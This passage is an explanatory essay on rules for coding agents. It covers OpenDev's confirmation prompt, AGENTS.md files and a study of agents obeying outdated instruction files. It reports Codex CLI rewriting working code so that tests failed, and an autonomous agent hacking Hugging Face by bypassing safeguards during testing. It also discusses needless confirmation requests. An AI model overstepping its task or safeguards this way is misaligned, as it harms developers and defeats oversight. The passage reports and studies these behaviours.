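OpenDev's prompt requires the agent to ask before deleting files, even if it has no doubts. The disadvantage is that the agent must also ask before deleting the packages. The prompt's general principle would allow that deletion, since it is local and easy to reverse, but "deleting files" is on the list of actions that need confirmation. The reason given in the prompt for these extra questions is that "the cost of pausing to confirm is low". That is reasonable when the developer is watching, but less so when she has to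 be interrupted, especially if she gets so many requests that she stops reading them.

Even a confirmation might not save the export, because the prompt includes nothing about backups and the developer may wrongly assume one exists. A rule that made the agent look for another copy first, and report what it found when asking for confirmation, would handle this case better than any of the four.

### Rules in AGENTS.md files

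Users can write such a rule themselves. Codex reads a file called AGENTS.md at the start of a session, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to record how to build a project, which conventions its code follows and what an agent must not touch, so the agent doesn't have to ask every time. But people rarely update the files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed after someone first saved them. For 24 days, the AGENTS.md file in Codex's own repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

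In October 2026, Xu and Wu tested what agents do with an outdated file. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might tell agents to report messages with `print()` when every module used Python's logging system:

`logger.info("received %d of %s at %s", quantity, sku, location)`

The agents had to add a feature that required four or five choices between the old convention and the current one. Xu and Wu used 16 kinds of convention and made each option the old one in some projects and the current one in others, so an agent's general preference for logging, say, would not favour either result. They tested Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project twice with the ordinary files and twice with one extra sentence in the user's own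 instruction file, for a total of 320 runs.

The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagreed, and to list the inconsistencies in its final reply.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Choices that matched the outdated file | 90.1% | – |
| Choices that matched the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
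| Runs in which all tests passed | 89.4% | 100% |

Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs without the sentence, but still usually followed the file. In one reply, it faulted the existing modules for going against CLAUDE.md. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

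Claude Code's behaviour resembles the advice to proceed on an assumption and report it. The report was accurate and would let a developer correct the new code or the file, but only if they read the closing message. Both agents worked unattended from a single request and couldn't ask questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have raised the conflict with a user who was present.

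Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the two sources reach the model. The harness puts the instruction file in a user message, while the existing code arrives as tool output. Companies train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that text planted in a web page can't take control of an agent. In the 2025 Model Spec, tool output has no authority of its own, so an outdated line in AGENTS.md takes priority over code that shows it is wrong.

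This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The added sentence also alerted the agent to a possible conflict, stated what the user wanted and required a report, and any of these might have contributed. A more direct test would move the same outdated line from the user message into a tool's output and change nothing else.

The sentence could also cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a team decides to store money as whole cents from now on, and updates AGENTS.md before it converts the old modules. An agent would see the same kind of conflict between the file and the code as in the experiment. With the sentence in place, it would probably copy the old convention, because it has no indication that the file is newer this time. It would at least report the inconsistency. The 91.4% measures how often agents obeyed the sentence, which equals how often they were right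 only because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects.

Xu and Wu suggest that agents should treat rules and descriptions differently. An agent can simply follow a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit", but it can check whether a description such as "We use print for progress messages" is still true. The distinction also helps with files about servers, where "Never delete a database on db2" is a rule and "db2 has nightly backups" is a description. If the backups have stopped, that description is worse than none, because it gives the agent a reason not to ask before deleting something. The sentence that Xu and Wu tested wouldn't help, since the project's code may not show whether the backups still run. A developer could instead name the command that lists recent backups and tell the agent to run it before any deletion.

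### Whether models follow the rules

A published rule shows how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may not fully follow it. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and is exploring new training methods to help them learn its principles.

In a prominent example of that gap, OpenAI disclosed before the revision that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. According to CNA, the case highlighted how advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing an assigned goal. The principle on side effects still had root authority at the time, the highest level in the Model Spec, but that wasn't enough to make the agent follow it. A single incident can't show how often models exceed their authority.

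Xu and Wu's agents followed written instructions too faithfully, but in logs of real sessions the most common complaint was that an agent had broken a stated constraint. These findings are compatible because the experiment used short tasks, with the instruction file still near the start of the prompt, while real sessions can run to dozens of messages. Bui describes instructions losing influence over long sessions, and has OpenDev repeat the relevant ones just before the agent makes a decision. A limit on what the agent may delete is also more likely than a coding convention to get in the way of finishing a task.

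Researchers can test whether a rule works by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it, as Xu and Wu did with their sentence. A similar test of OpenDev's action-safety prompt would need tasks with harmless deletions as well as dangerous ones, so that researchers could also count needless questions.
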